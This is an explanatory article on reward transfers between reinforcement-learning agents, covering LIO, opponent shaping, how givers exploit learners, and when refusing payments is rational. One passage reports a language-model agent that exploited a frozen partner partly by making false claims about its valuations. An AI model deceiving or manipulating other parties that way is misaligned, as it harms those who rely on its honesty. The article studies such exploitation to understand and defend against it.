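# Reputation mechanisms that let learning agents refuse rewards from untrustworthy sources

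## What is a reward between learning agents, and who proposed letting them refuse it?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In some versions, one agent can add to another's reward. This changes the recipient's behaviour, because its learning rule treats the addition like any other reward. Such rewards can get self-interested agents to cooperate, but they also let the sender influence what the recipient learns. Since 2020, a few researchers have therefore suggested that an agent should be able to refuse some rewards, depending on who sends them.

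### Reward, policy and return

A reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent observes. Its return is the sum of its rewards over an episode (a stretch of play), usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its expected return. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives these standard definitions.

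Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network. The agent plays an episode, works out for each action $a_t$ the return $G_t$ that followed it, and updates:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\, G_t$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observed, $\pi_\theta$ is its policy and β sets the size of the step. The gradient term is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. A large positive return moves the parameters far in that direction, and a negative return moves them the other way. The reward has no other effect, and the agent doesn't store or spend it.

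With several learners, each agent has its own reward, and that reward depends on what everybody does. Each agent also faces a moving target, since the others keep changing their policies too. The interesting cases are those where the agents' interests partly conflict, above all social dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, use these rewards for an agent facing one other player:

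| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1 | −3 |
| Agent defects | 0 | −2 |

Defecting gives a player exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But if both defect, they get −2 each instead of the −1 each they would have got by cooperating. Yang and colleagues run a repeated version in which an episode lasts five rounds and both agents see what happened in the previous round.

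### Adding a payment to another agent's reward

In the standard setting only the environment hands out rewards, so one agent can influence another only through its own actions in the game. Yang and colleagues added a second channel. Each of their agents has, besides its policy, an incentive function: a separate network that takes in the agent's own observation and the other agents' actions, and puts out a reward for each of the others. A recipient *j* then learns from the total

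$$r^j = r^{j,\text{env}} + \sum_{i \neq j} r^j_{\eta^i}(o^i, a^{-i})$$

The first term is the reward from the environment. Each term in the sum is the incentive from one giver *i*, which depends on the giver's observation $o^i$, the actions $a^{-i}$ of everyone except the giver, and the parameters $\eta^i$ of the giver's incentive function. The sum runs over all other agents and is unweighted, so an incentive from a giver that has repeatedly treated the recipient badly counts as much as one from a reliable partner.

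The giver trains its incentive function to increase its own environmental return by influencing what the recipient learns. This is a form of opponent shaping, in which one agent steers how another learns for its own benefit. Incentives in this system range from zero to a cap of 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the other games, so a giver can reward the recipient but cannot fine it. Opponent shaping doesn't require payments, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends it to agents built on language models.

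Systems differ in what the giver of a reward gives up. In "gifting", as Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, an agent gives away some of its own reward. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) compares two rules: the giver takes a penalty equal to the gift, or it draws on a fixed budget for each episode. Yang and colleagues use neither rule, and *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) points out that their incentives don't come out of the giver's own reward. A separate cost term restrains the incentive function, with a weight of 0.0001 in Cleanup and zero in the prisoner's dilemma. The recipient's formula is the same in every case, but the rule for giving determines whether a refused reward saves the giver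 anything.

### Why this is not ordinary trade

A reward changes how a policy-gradient learner behaves, whereas a seller weighs a payment, accepts it, and is otherwise unchanged. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward in this kind of learning is reinforcement, which makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and not a good that the agent holds. This point follows directly from the update rule and doesn't depend on the essay's larger, disputed thesis that trained agents will mostly not end up pursuing reward for its own sake.

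The prisoner's dilemma shows this in numbers. Suppose the giver sends $\eta_C$ whenever the recipient cooperates and $\eta_D$ whenever it defects, and let θ now stand for the recipient's probability of cooperating. Yang and colleagues derive the change in θ from one exact learning step with step size α:

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,(\eta_C - \eta_D - 1)$$

Without incentives, the bracket is −1 and cooperation declines at every step. With a reward of 1.5 for cooperating and nothing for defecting, the bracket is +0.5 and cooperation rises. The recipient never considers an offer. If the giver then stops giving rewards, the bracket returns to −1, but θ starts from wherever the rewards left it, so the giver keeps getting cooperation it no longer rewards until the recipient unlearns the habit. Real learners estimate this step from samples of their own play, which can make unlearning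 even slower, because an agent that almost never defects rarely finds out what defecting would bring.

### Escape Room and Cleanup

Two further games separate the agent that does the work from the agent that profits, which the prisoner's dilemma does not.

Yang and colleagues designed Escape Room. In the two-player version, both agents start between a lever and a door, and the door opens only if one agent is at the lever. The agent that pulls the lever gets a reward of −1, and the other then gets 10 at the door, which ends the episode. An agent that walks to the door while nobody is at the lever also gets −1, and an agent that stands still gets 0. An episode lasts at most five steps. The best joint reward is 9, but one agent gets 10 and the other gets −1.

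The agent at the lever would have done better by not moving. If its best alternative is to stay at the start, its opportunity cost, meaning what it gives up by doing what the giver wants, is 1. An incentive of 2 would leave it with +1 and, if the incentive is deducted from the giver's reward, leave the agent at the door with 8. At each step, the agents commit to their actions and disclose them, then give incentives. No agent promises an incentive in advance, so a giver that stops giving them breaks no agreement. In an asymmetric variant, only one agent can use the door. The other can't earn a positive reward from the environment, so any gain must come from the giver.

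Cleanup is larger and closer to a video game. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) described it in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Agents move around a grid and get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Waste builds up in a body of water away from the apple field, slowing apple growth and stopping it completely past a certain level. Each episode starts just past that level, so an agent has to clean before any apples grow. Cleaning earns no reward directly, and while one agent cleans, the others can stay in the field and collect apples. To check that this is a social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues trained groups in which some agents could not clean, then compared what a cleaner and a free-rider earned for each number of other cleaners.

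Studies of "Cleanup" use different versions of the game, though. Hughes and colleagues had five players, who could fine one another with a beam. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of test games for multi-agent learning, has seven players, and their beam removes a player for 50 steps. Yang and colleagues used a small map with two agents, removed the beam, and fixed the direction the agents face so that cleaning always requires a walk to the river. Without the beam, agents can directly affect each other's rewards only by giving rewards.

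### The proposals of 2020 and 2021

The idea of refusal first appears as the last of four open questions at the end of Yang and colleagues' paper. They note that their method "assumes that recipients cannot reject an incentive", and suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some incentives, "based on its appraisal of the other agents' behavior". They don't specify a mechanism for this or test it. They also don't present refusal as a safeguard. In a separate statement on broader impact, they worry that an agent might misuse its incentive function to exploit others, and suggest drawing on research into reward tampering, meaning interference with the process that produces an agent's reward.

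*Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a review of the field, lists seven research directions, the last of which is "allowing agents to reject incentives based on the reputation of the giver". The last four directions follow Yang and colleagues' four questions in order, so this one looks like their suggestion restated, with "appraisal" of behaviour changed to "reputation". I think the change matters, because an agent can appraise what others are doing now without knowing who they are, but a reputation requires that the recipient can tell givers apart and that somebody remembers what each of them did.

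The review also gives a reason for letting agents refuse rewards, which is that learning from another agent's incentives means trusting that agent's judgement of what is worth doing. Most earlier experiments had used populations of identical or very similar agents, where such trust is fairly safe. Chelărescu asks what happens if one agent is competing with the rest and can still send rewards. The review raises a related objection to designs in which a central planner hands out rewards and punishments. If agents cannot refuse them, the outcome depends entirely on the planner's good will. Like Yang and colleagues, Chelărescu did not build a refusal mechanism at this stage. In a master's thesis the same year, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chelărescu built a form of refusal that did not use reputation.

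Related work had already let agents refuse offers. Du and colleagues describe contracts between learning agents, in which one agent proposes terms and the contract becomes binding only if the other accepts. An agent that rejects a contract knows the terms and decides before it acts. In Yang and colleagues' system, the recipient gets an incentive as a number, with no terms attached, once its action is fixed.

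### Three things "refuse" can mean

An agent can decline a reward from another agent, which stops the transfer. If the transfer would have come out of the giver's own reward or budget, the giver keeps that amount. An agent can also let the transfer go through but leave it out of the reward it learns from. In Chelărescu's thesis, for example, the recipient can take an action that discards incoming incentives, but the giver still loses what it sent. Or an agent can learn from the transferred reward and still not do what it was meant to encourage.

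To resist manipulation, an agent has to refuse an incentive by keeping it out of the reward it learns from. An agent that only fails to do what the incentive was for has no protection, though an observer might conclude that it had refused. With an incentive of 0.5 for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, the bracket in the learning step is −0.5, so the recipient still drifts towards defection. But the incentive has halved the speed of the drift, and a second giver who added 0.6 would reverse it.

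In a system like Yang and colleagues', declining a reward and discarding it have the same effect on the recipient. The essay *Models don't get reward* explains that the training process uses the reward to alter the model, and the model itself never receives anything. A reward left out of the update therefore doesn't change the recipient. The two do differ for the giver, which loses something each time the recipient discards a reward but can repeat a declined offer without loss. An agent with real money, such as a trading program with a bank balance, could also keep the payment and learn nothing from it. The program would benefit, but the giver would probably not accept this for long.

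### Reputation and trust

A recipient can decide whose rewards to refuse by using reputation, a record of each giver's past conduct. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) distinguishes between records an agent builds from its own experience and records based on others' reports, received through gossip or some other channel. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent's reputation is a running average of its neighbours' assessments of it, and a smoothing parameter controls how quickly new assessments displace old ones.

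Trust is an expectation that somebody draws from such a record. A trust score expresses it as the probability that the giver will behave well next time. The same record can justify different scores. Suppose a giver kept up its rewards in nine out of ten episodes and lapsed in the latest one. A recipient that counts all episodes equally will put the probability of good conduct at about 0.9, while one that gives most weight to recent episodes will put it much lower.

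The usefulness of a reputation also depends on which behaviour it records. In the 2025 experiments just mentioned, neighbours assess how an agent plays the game, and agents use these reputations to decide whether to cooperate, but no agent turns down a reward. Such a reputation might be a poor guide to whose rewards to accept, because an agent can clean the river in every episode and still reward others for doing things that leave them worse off.

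## How can a reward-giver exploit an agent that learns from its rewards?

The simplest way for a giver to exploit an agent is to reward it until it has learned to do something against its own interest, then stop the rewards while the agent carries on. This can arise from ordinary training, without any plan, if the giver learns to raise its own return and give out less reward. Much of the evidence comes from Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), a system in which Yang and colleagues gave each agent an incentive function.

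### How LIO trains the giver

A LIO agent trains its policy on everything it receives, but it trains its incentive function separately, by repeating four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and givers send incentives during it.
2. Each recipient updates its policy on its total reward, incentives included.
3. The agents play a second episode with their updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to raise its own environmental return in the second episode, minus a cost for what it gave in the first.

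The second episode is needed because an incentive has no effect until the recipient has updated. An ordinary learner with an extra "give reward" action looks for the benefit within the same episode, where giving only lowers its own return. In the experiments, these learners sometimes solved Escape Room, but their results varied widely between runs.

In symbols, one optimisation problem sits inside another. The giver *i* solves the outer one:

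$$\max_{\eta^i}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat{r}^{\,i,\text{env}}_t\Big] \;-\; \lambda \sum_t \gamma^t\, \big\lVert r_{\eta^i}(o^i_t, a^{-i}_t)\big\rVert_1$$

In the inner problem, each recipient *j* tries to maximise its own total return. It takes the policy-gradient step described earlier, which updates its parameters from $\theta^j$ to $\hat{\theta}^j$.

Hats mark quantities from the second episode. The first term of the outer problem is the giver's expected environmental return after the recipients have updated. The second term sums the sizes of all the incentives the giver sent in the first episode, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The recipient's total return includes the incentives, so its new policy depends on the giver's parameters $\eta^i$.

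To find out which way to change its incentives, the giver applies the chain rule to its expected return $J^i$, the first term of the outer problem:

$$\nabla_{\eta^i} J^i = \sum_{j \neq i} \big(\nabla_{\eta^i} \hat{\theta}^j\big)^{\!\top}\, \nabla_{\hat{\theta}^j} J^i$$

The first factor measures how a slightly different incentive would have changed the recipient's new policy. The second measures how that change in policy would affect the giver's return. The giver's objective doesn't include the recipient's return, so nothing in the training favours incentives that help the recipient over ones that harm it.

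The giver needs a lot of information about the recipients. In the basic version, it has direct access to their parameters and gradients. In a decentralised version, it fits a model of each recipient's policy to that recipient's observed actions, then simulates the update. It still needs to know each recipient's observations and rewards. This version also solved Escape Room, but more slowly.

### What LIO achieved

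LIO agents found a near-optimal division of labour. In two-player Escape Room, their collective return came close to the maximum of 9. In a three-player version that needs two agents at the lever, it came close to 8. Ordinary policy-gradient agents ended with negative collective returns in both versions. In Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. In the prisoner's dilemma, two LIO agents learned to cooperate and earned a joint reward near −2 per round.

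Yang and colleagues also paired a LIO agent, which can give rewards, with an ordinary policy-gradient agent in the prisoner's dilemma. The ordinary agent learned to cooperate while the LIO agent defected, so their collective reward was near −3. Before incentives, the LIO agent received 0 and the ordinary agent received −3.

This arrangement need not be exploitative. When the recipient cooperates, the giver gains 2, whichever move the giver makes, and the recipient loses only 1. Any incentive between 1 and 2 therefore leaves both better off than mutual defection, which gives each −2. With an incentive of 1.5, the recipient gets −1.5. The cost weight λ was zero in this game, so the giver had no reason to keep the incentive small. In the exact version of the algorithm, the incentive for cooperating rises at every update, and at the cap of 3 the recipient would get 0. The arrangement becomes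 exploitative only if the incentive drops below 1 while the recipient keeps cooperating.

### Paying until the habit forms

A reward-giver exploited a learning agent in the asymmetric Escape Room, where only one agent can use the door. Yang and colleagues paired a LIO giver with a policy-gradient recipient, and the pair quickly reached a combined return near 9. But the recipient's average reward, including incentives, stayed between −1 and 0, below the 0 it would have earned by never moving. They explain that the incentive only has to exceed 1 early in training. By the time the recipient's policy favors the lever, its exploration is also decreasing, so it may never go back to standing still. In the symmetric game, they also observed that the giver didn't always need to give anything.

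The giver's objective explains why the incentive falls. When the recipient pulls the lever almost every time, the gradient term for that action in its learning step is close to zero, so changing the incentive hardly changes the recipient's next policy. The giver's gradient then reflects little benefit from giving but still includes the penalty for it, so further training reduces the incentive. LIO givers make no binding promise to maintain it.

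How badly this hurts the recipient depends on how fast it unlearns cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the exact learning step, α/(1−γ) set to 0.01 and one round per step, an incentive of 1.5 for cooperating raises the recipient's probability of cooperating from 0.1 to 0.9 in 160 steps. It cooperates in about 80 of those rounds and gains 0.5 on each compared with always defecting, or 40 in total. When the giver stops the incentive, the probability falls back to 0.1 in 80 steps. The recipient cooperates in about 40 of those rounds and loses 1 on each, which cancels its earlier gain.

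The giver comes out 120 ahead, because it gets 2 from each of 120 rounds of cooperation and spends 120 on incentives. So against this learner, cutting the payment lets the giver take all the gains from cooperation, but it doesn't leave the recipient with less than it could have earned alone. The recipient would end up below that level only if it unlearned cooperation more slowly than it learned it. If the habit took 160 steps to fade instead of 80, the recipient would lose 80 in the second stretch and finish 40 behind. Reducing exploration over time, as in Escape Room, slows unlearning in this way.

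*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024) studies a close parallel in economic theory, in which a principal pays an agent for its work. Against some common learning algorithms, the principal can offer a good contract for a while and then pay nothing, and the agent keeps working and only gradually shifts to less demanding actions. But in the paper's example, the principal can earn no more than the best fixed contract would yield if the agent has low "swap regret", meaning that the agent could not have gained much by consistently replacing one of its actions with another. The learning rule alone protects this agent, without the agent refusing rewards or relying on reputation.

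*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) studies how little a mediator can pay to steer no-regret learners, which do about as well in the long run as they would have done with the best single strategy in hindsight. The average payment per round can shrink towards zero, but the total must be allowed to grow without limit. The result applies to steering towards an equilibrium, an outcome that no player can improve on by changing its own behaviour alone. Pulling the lever for nothing isn't an equilibrium, since the agent does better by standing still. A no-regret learner would eventually stop pulling it unless somebody kept compensating it.

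### Measuring exploitation

Chelărescu turned the recipient's shortfall into a metric. For agent *i* in episode *t*:

$$e^i_t = \max\big(0,\; G^i_{t,\text{alone}} - G^i_{t,\text{incentives}}\big)$$

The first return is what the agent gets when all agents learn independently, without incentives. The second is what it gets when the agents exchange incentives. It includes both environmental rewards and incentives. If the incentives leave the agent better off, the metric is zero.

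The metric can miss exploitation because the first return records what independent learners achieved, and they may have learned badly. This is a problem in the original Escape Room, where an agent gets 10 for reaching the door while the other is at the lever. Independent learners sometimes do this by chance. The large reward reinforces going to the door, and both end up walking straight there for −1. An agent at the lever that receives no reward from the other also gets −1, so the metric shows no exploitation, even though either agent could have gotten 0 by standing still.

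Chelărescu therefore lowered the door's reward to 1.1 and left everything else unchanged. Independent agents then learned to stay put and got 0. The lower reward also makes a fair deal much harder to find, since the agent at the lever needs at least 1 and the agent at the door has only 1.1 to give.

When two LIO agents had no way to refuse rewards, one learned to take the whole reward from the door, and the other kept going to the lever after the incentives had stopped. An unpaid trip to the lever costs 1, so this second agent earned less than the 0 it would have earned alone. The pair's joint return in such an episode is still 0.1, slightly more than if both stood still, so the total alone would make this look like successful cooperation. The thesis plots a single learning curve for each agent, so it's unclear how often training ends this way. When Chelărescu added refusal to the same game,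 the exploitation fell, but the agents also stopped cooperating.

### When the giver loses

The giver can also end up worse off. Chelărescu trained two LIO agents in Cleanup, deducting every incentive from the giver's return. The agents swapped roles during training, but at each point one mostly cleaned and the other mostly collected apples. The one collecting apples gave away so much that its return was about −60, while the cleaner's was about +100. Independent learners got about +5 each. Whenever the giver reduced its incentive enough to profit, the other agent stopped cleaning.

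By the same metric, the giver's shortfall is about 65. Chelărescu notes that letting recipients refuse would not help, because they gain from these incentives and have no reason to turn them down. The giver needs some limit on how much it gives.

A likely cause is the low weight that the giver's training objective puts on the cost of incentives. Chelărescu kept LIO's default settings, which set this weight, λ, to 0.0001 in Cleanup. A giver that sends incentives worth 100 lowers its training objective by only about 0.01, although the thesis then counts the full 100 against it. In Escape Room, where the recipient was the loser, the weight is 1. The games differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Yang and colleagues found the weight hard to set. If it is too high, the incentives shrink to zero before the agents have learned what the incentives do. If giving has no cost,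 the giver may send incentives that serve no purpose.

Agents also overspent in an earlier paper, Lupu and Precup's *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Ten agents could send each other rewards in Harvest, a game in which apples stop growing back if the agents pick a patch bare. The paper compared a rule that deducts each gift from the sender's reward with two rules that let the sender draw on a separate budget. Under the deduction rule, agents at first gave away more than they collected, and only later learned to gather enough. Yet this was also the only rule under which the group's average return didn't collapse partway through training. Chelărescu cites this result in support of deducting incentives from the sender's reward, but notes that the sender then gains by cutting them once the other agent's behaviour has settled.

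### Steering a learner without paying it

An agent can also exploit a learner through its moves in the game. It can make cooperation rewarding for the learner by cooperating whenever the learner does, and later stop cooperating. This reward comes from the environment, so refusing every incentive doesn't protect the learner.

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) trained a "shaper" against a learner over long trials of many episodes. The learner updated its policy after each episode, while the shaper updated only at the end of the trial, based on its total reward. The shaper also kept its memory between episodes, so it could track how the learner was changing. In the Coin Game, a small grid-world relative of the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 4.63 per episode and the learner −3.35. When an ordinary learner took the shaper's place,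 both players' scores stayed between −0.3 and 0.7.

This might exaggerate how easy shaping is, since Khan and colleagues found that quite simple strategies can shape others in the Coin Game. Shaping also doesn't always hurt the other player. In a larger grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 22.44 and the learner 21.49, while players without a shaper earned roughly 5 to 7 each.

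*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* repeats the experiment with Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The shaper saw the last move and a running count of past outcomes, in plain text. When two ordinary learners played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both ended up defecting and earned 1 each per round. When a shaper played against a learner, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and the learner earned 0.10, although the learner could have guaranteed at least 1 by always defecting.

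The shaper cooperated often at first. It then cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the other agent cooperating, and then let it decline slowly. This resembles rewarding an agent until the habit forms, with cooperation as the reward. A giver with a reputation could do something similar by building a good record in order to abuse it.

Further runs varied how cooperative the opponent was at the start:

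| Opponent's initial probability of cooperating | Shaper's reward per round | Opponent's reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.75 | 3.99 | 0.01 |
| about 0.50 | 3.95 | 0.04 |
| about 0.25 | 3.98 | 0.07 |

Starting out uncooperative hardly protected the opponent. The shaper still exploited it, but only after cooperating for longer, and it ended up cooperating slightly more than it did with trusting opponents.

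The same method can help both players. In Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best if both go for the stag, it raised each player's reward from 1.30 to 3.96. These results all come from one small model that chose between two moves and could neither talk nor send incentives, so it's uncertain how well they apply to larger models or freer interactions.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to serve as a shaping agent's learning rule. When in use, the rule takes in only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen, much less than LIO requires. Against an ordinary learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players at first cooperated about half the time. After 50 matches, the ordinary learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the shaper in 16.4%. Under the study's payoffs, these rates give the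 shaper about 4.4 per round and the learner about 0.6. The learner could again have had at least 1 by always defecting.

Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with the shaper using its final policy throughout, and the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. So the exploitation came from how the shaper changed its behaviour over time, and an observer who judged it by any single match could miss this. The shaper didn't exploit a copy of itself, and the two reached mutual cooperation in 99.8% of the final rounds.

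The ordinary learner in this study received less than it could have guaranteed itself, even though it takes exact gradient steps like the recipient in the worked example above. The recipient in the example can't fall below its guaranteed amount, because it adjusts a single number and the giver's own moves don't depend on the recipient's. The learner here has no such protection, because it adjusts a separate probability for each possible outcome of the previous round and the shaper responds to its moves.

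An agent can be exploited even if its parameters never change. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained a sequence model, the type of network behind language models, against many random strategies in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. It learned to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and play the best response. They then froze its parameters and trained a second agent against it, which learned to extort it by getting it to cooperate on unfair terms and taking the larger share of the reward. Keeping an incentive out of the training reward would not protect such an agent, because it adapts without changing its parameters.

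A fixed agent can resist exploitation by retaliating. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models in a game where two players exchange messages and then divide coins. An agent trained only for its own reward learned to exploit a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, partly by making false claims about which of them valued the coins more. Piche and colleagues then trained other agents with Advantage Alignment, a method that rewards an agent for helping partners that have treated it well and for working against those that have not. A new agent trained against one of these could not gain by exploiting it and learned to cooperate. The method isn't fully reliable, since two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents.

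Protecting agents from extortion could also remove a cause of cooperation. When Weis and colleagues set two extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more. Agents trained against a mixture of learners and fixed strategies also learned to cooperate, without knowing which they were facing. But when the researchers told the agents at the start of each game which kind of opponent they had, the agents no longer had to work it out by adapting during play, and they learned to defect.

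## When is it rational to refuse a payment?

Refusing a payment is rational if accepting it would leave the recipient worse off in the end. This can happen even though the payment is added to whatever the environment gives. A short, valid argument concludes that an offer of payment can never hurt the recipient, but it relies on five assumptions, and refusing can be the better choice when one of them is false.

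### Why a payment seems unable to hurt

Suppose a recipient can choose among several actions, and action $a$ brings it $u(a)$ from the environment. A giver promises to add $t(a)$, which is never negative. The best return the recipient can reach with the promise is then at least as high as the best return without it:

$$\max_a\,[u(a)+t(a)] \;\ge\; \max_a u(a)$$

A promised payment cannot lower the recipient's best reachable return. The recipient can still choose the action that was best before the promise and get the same reward from the environment, and the payment can only add to it. In Escape Room, where pulling the lever gives a reward of -1, an offer of 2 for pulling it raises the best reachable return from 0 to 1. An offer of 0.5 leaves it at 0, because the recipient can keep standing still.

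The argument assumes that:

- the giver pays what it promised
- the recipient can change its action as soon as the payments change
- everybody else acts the same way whether or not the recipient accepts
- accepting or refusing now has no effect on later offers
- the recipient knows what each action is worth, and doesn't take a payment as a sign that the action is good.

A one-off sale between strangers, enforceable in court, nearly meets all five conditions, but a policy-gradient learner that repeatedly interacts with the same giver may meet none.

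### Broken promises and lasting habits

If the giver may break its promise, the recipient should multiply the payment by the probability of receiving it. Suppose the recipient loses 1 by pulling the lever, and the giver offers 2 for doing so but pays only with probability $q$. The recipient's expected gain is $2q-1$, so it should refuse unless the giver pays more than half the time. A record of the giver's conduct can help the recipient estimate $q$.

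In Yang and colleagues' system, the recipient has already taken the loss when the incentive arrives, so refusing it only makes the current episode worse. Refusal can still help in the long run, because the habit that the incentives reinforce may outlast them. In the earlier example with slow unlearning, the recipient finished 40 behind, but it would have roughly broken even if it had refused every incentive from the start. It would have done better still by taking the early payments and quitting when they stopped, so refusing everything is only a fallback for a learner that can't quit in time.

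### When accepting changes what the giver does

A recipient can have reason to refuse a payment even if the giver always pays. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, study games in which the players promise each other payments before they play. They announce their promises at the same time. The promises are public and binding, can't be negative, and can depend on what anybody does in the game.

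In the main example, Ann and Bob can each contribute one unit to a public good. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. Contributing costs 5, so if both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. The table gives Ann's payoff first:

| | Bob contributes | Bob doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ann contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Ann doesn't | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and payments seem to solve it. If Ann contributes, Bob gains 2 by holding back and Ann loses 3. So Ann would be willing to pay Bob 2 to contribute, and Bob would do the same for Ann. If both promise this, neither gains by holding back. When both contribute, the payments cancel out and each player gets 2.

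But Ann can do better. Suppose Bob still promises 2 for Ann's contribution, while Ann now promises Bob slightly more than 1, written 1 + ε, for each unit that either of them contributes. The payoffs become:

| | Bob contributes | Bob doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ann contributes | 2 − 2ε, 2 + 2ε | −ε, 3 + ε |
| Ann doesn't | 3 − ε, ε | 0, 0 |

Ann is now better off not contributing, whatever Bob does. Bob can then get ε by contributing or 0 by holding back, so he contributes alone. Ann ends up with almost 3 and Bob with almost nothing.

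Ann promises that if she contributes, she will hand back more than half of the 2 that Bob offered her. That leaves too little to make contributing worthwhile, so she doesn't contribute and never has to pay. Jackson and Wilkie remark that a player can refuse an offer by announcing a transfer that undoes it, and can also undo one part and keep the rest. Ann undoes part of Bob's offer, so in this example the player who refuses is the one who takes advantage.

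Bob can use the same tool by announcing that he will return whatever Ann pays, while keeping his own offer of 2. He then does best by not contributing, and Ann does best by contributing, since this brings her −1 + 2 = 1 instead of 0. Bob benefits from refusing Ann's payment because it leads her to contribute, which gives him 4 − 2 = 2 instead of ε.

Bob has to return the money. If he only left it out of his own calculations, as the recipients in Chelărescu's thesis do when they discard an incentive, Ann would still lose it by contributing. Neither would contribute, and both would get 0. Declining a payment and discarding it can therefore have quite different results when the giver's promise also constrains the giver's own choice.

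Ann could answer Bob's refusal with a new promise, and whatever promises the two make, at least one of them would gain by changing theirs. Each player could get almost 3 by being the only one to make promises, but together they can get at most 4. Jackson and Wilkie find that in equilibrium the players randomise over their promises, and the outcome is inefficient.

Bob's loss from accepting Ann's offer is relative to efficient play, in which he gets 2. He still does slightly better than without any payments, when both players hold back and get 0. Another of their games is harsher on the recipient:

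| | Bob: left | Bob: centre | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: up | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: middle | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Without payments, up and left is an equilibrium that gives each player 2. If only Ann can make promises, she can promise Bob a large sum if she plays anything except middle, and ε if he plays centre. Ann will then certainly play middle, and Bob's best reply is centre. His payoff falls from 2 to ε, even though every promised payment is positive. Bob can restore the original game by declining both promises, which makes 2 each possible again but not guaranteed.

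These results depend on the exact payoffs. Jackson and Wilkie give a second prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. A player who defects and pays the other to cooperate can get at most 3, no more than from mutual cooperation, so cooperation can survive. The same holds in Yang and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays −1 each. A player who defects and pays the other slightly more than 1 to cooperate ends up just below −1.

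A commitment is harder for one recipient to undo by refusing payment when it is made to several players. Suppose Ann commits to not taking an action by promising to pay Bob and a third player a large sum M each if she takes it. Bob can give back his M, but Ann would still owe M to the third player. To cancel her whole loss, Bob would have to pay her 2M after receiving only M. Efficient outcomes are therefore easier to sustain with three or more players, because the players can rely on each other's commitments.

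Jackson and Wilkie suggest that two players both sign a contract that rules out further one-sided promises. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four arrangements, including agreed contracts, with six language models in four social dilemmas. The models always defected when they played each game once without any of these arrangements. Contracts and mediators (third parties that play on behalf of those who delegate to them) produced the most cooperation. This is evidence for agreed payments as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the right to refuse contributed.

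### Why anyone would decline a favour

Accepting a payment can also change how the giver behaves in later rounds. Lau (2015) notes in *Soft transactions* that models of reciprocity let players accept every favour automatically, as if no rational player would turn down a benefit. In Lau's model, a favour happens only if one player offers it and the other accepts. Each accepted favour adds to a "soft debt", a running balance between the two. Both players use this balance to decide whether to help, so a player who owes more can expect less help in future.

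The price of a favour is the resulting fall in what the relationship is worth to the recipient:

$$\text{price} = \delta\,[V(D) - V(D-d)]$$

Here $D$ is the amount the other player owes the recipient, $d$ is the debt that the favour adds, $V$ is the expected future value of the relationship at a given balance, and δ is the discount factor. The recipient should accept only if the favour's benefit exceeds the discounted future value lost by taking on the debt.

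Suppose that in each round one of two agents, picked at random, needs a favour worth either 1 or 2 to it, with equal probability. The other agent loses half that amount by helping, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. The agents help each other as long as neither ends up owing more than 1, and stop for good if the debt ever passes this limit. By Lau's equations, the relationship is then worth 3.28 to an agent with an even balance and 2.62 to an agent that owes 1. An agent with an even balance should therefore accept a favour worth 1, because it loses only about 0.62 in discounted future value. It should decline a favour worth 2, because it would pass the limit and lose the relationship, which is worth 3.11 after discounting.

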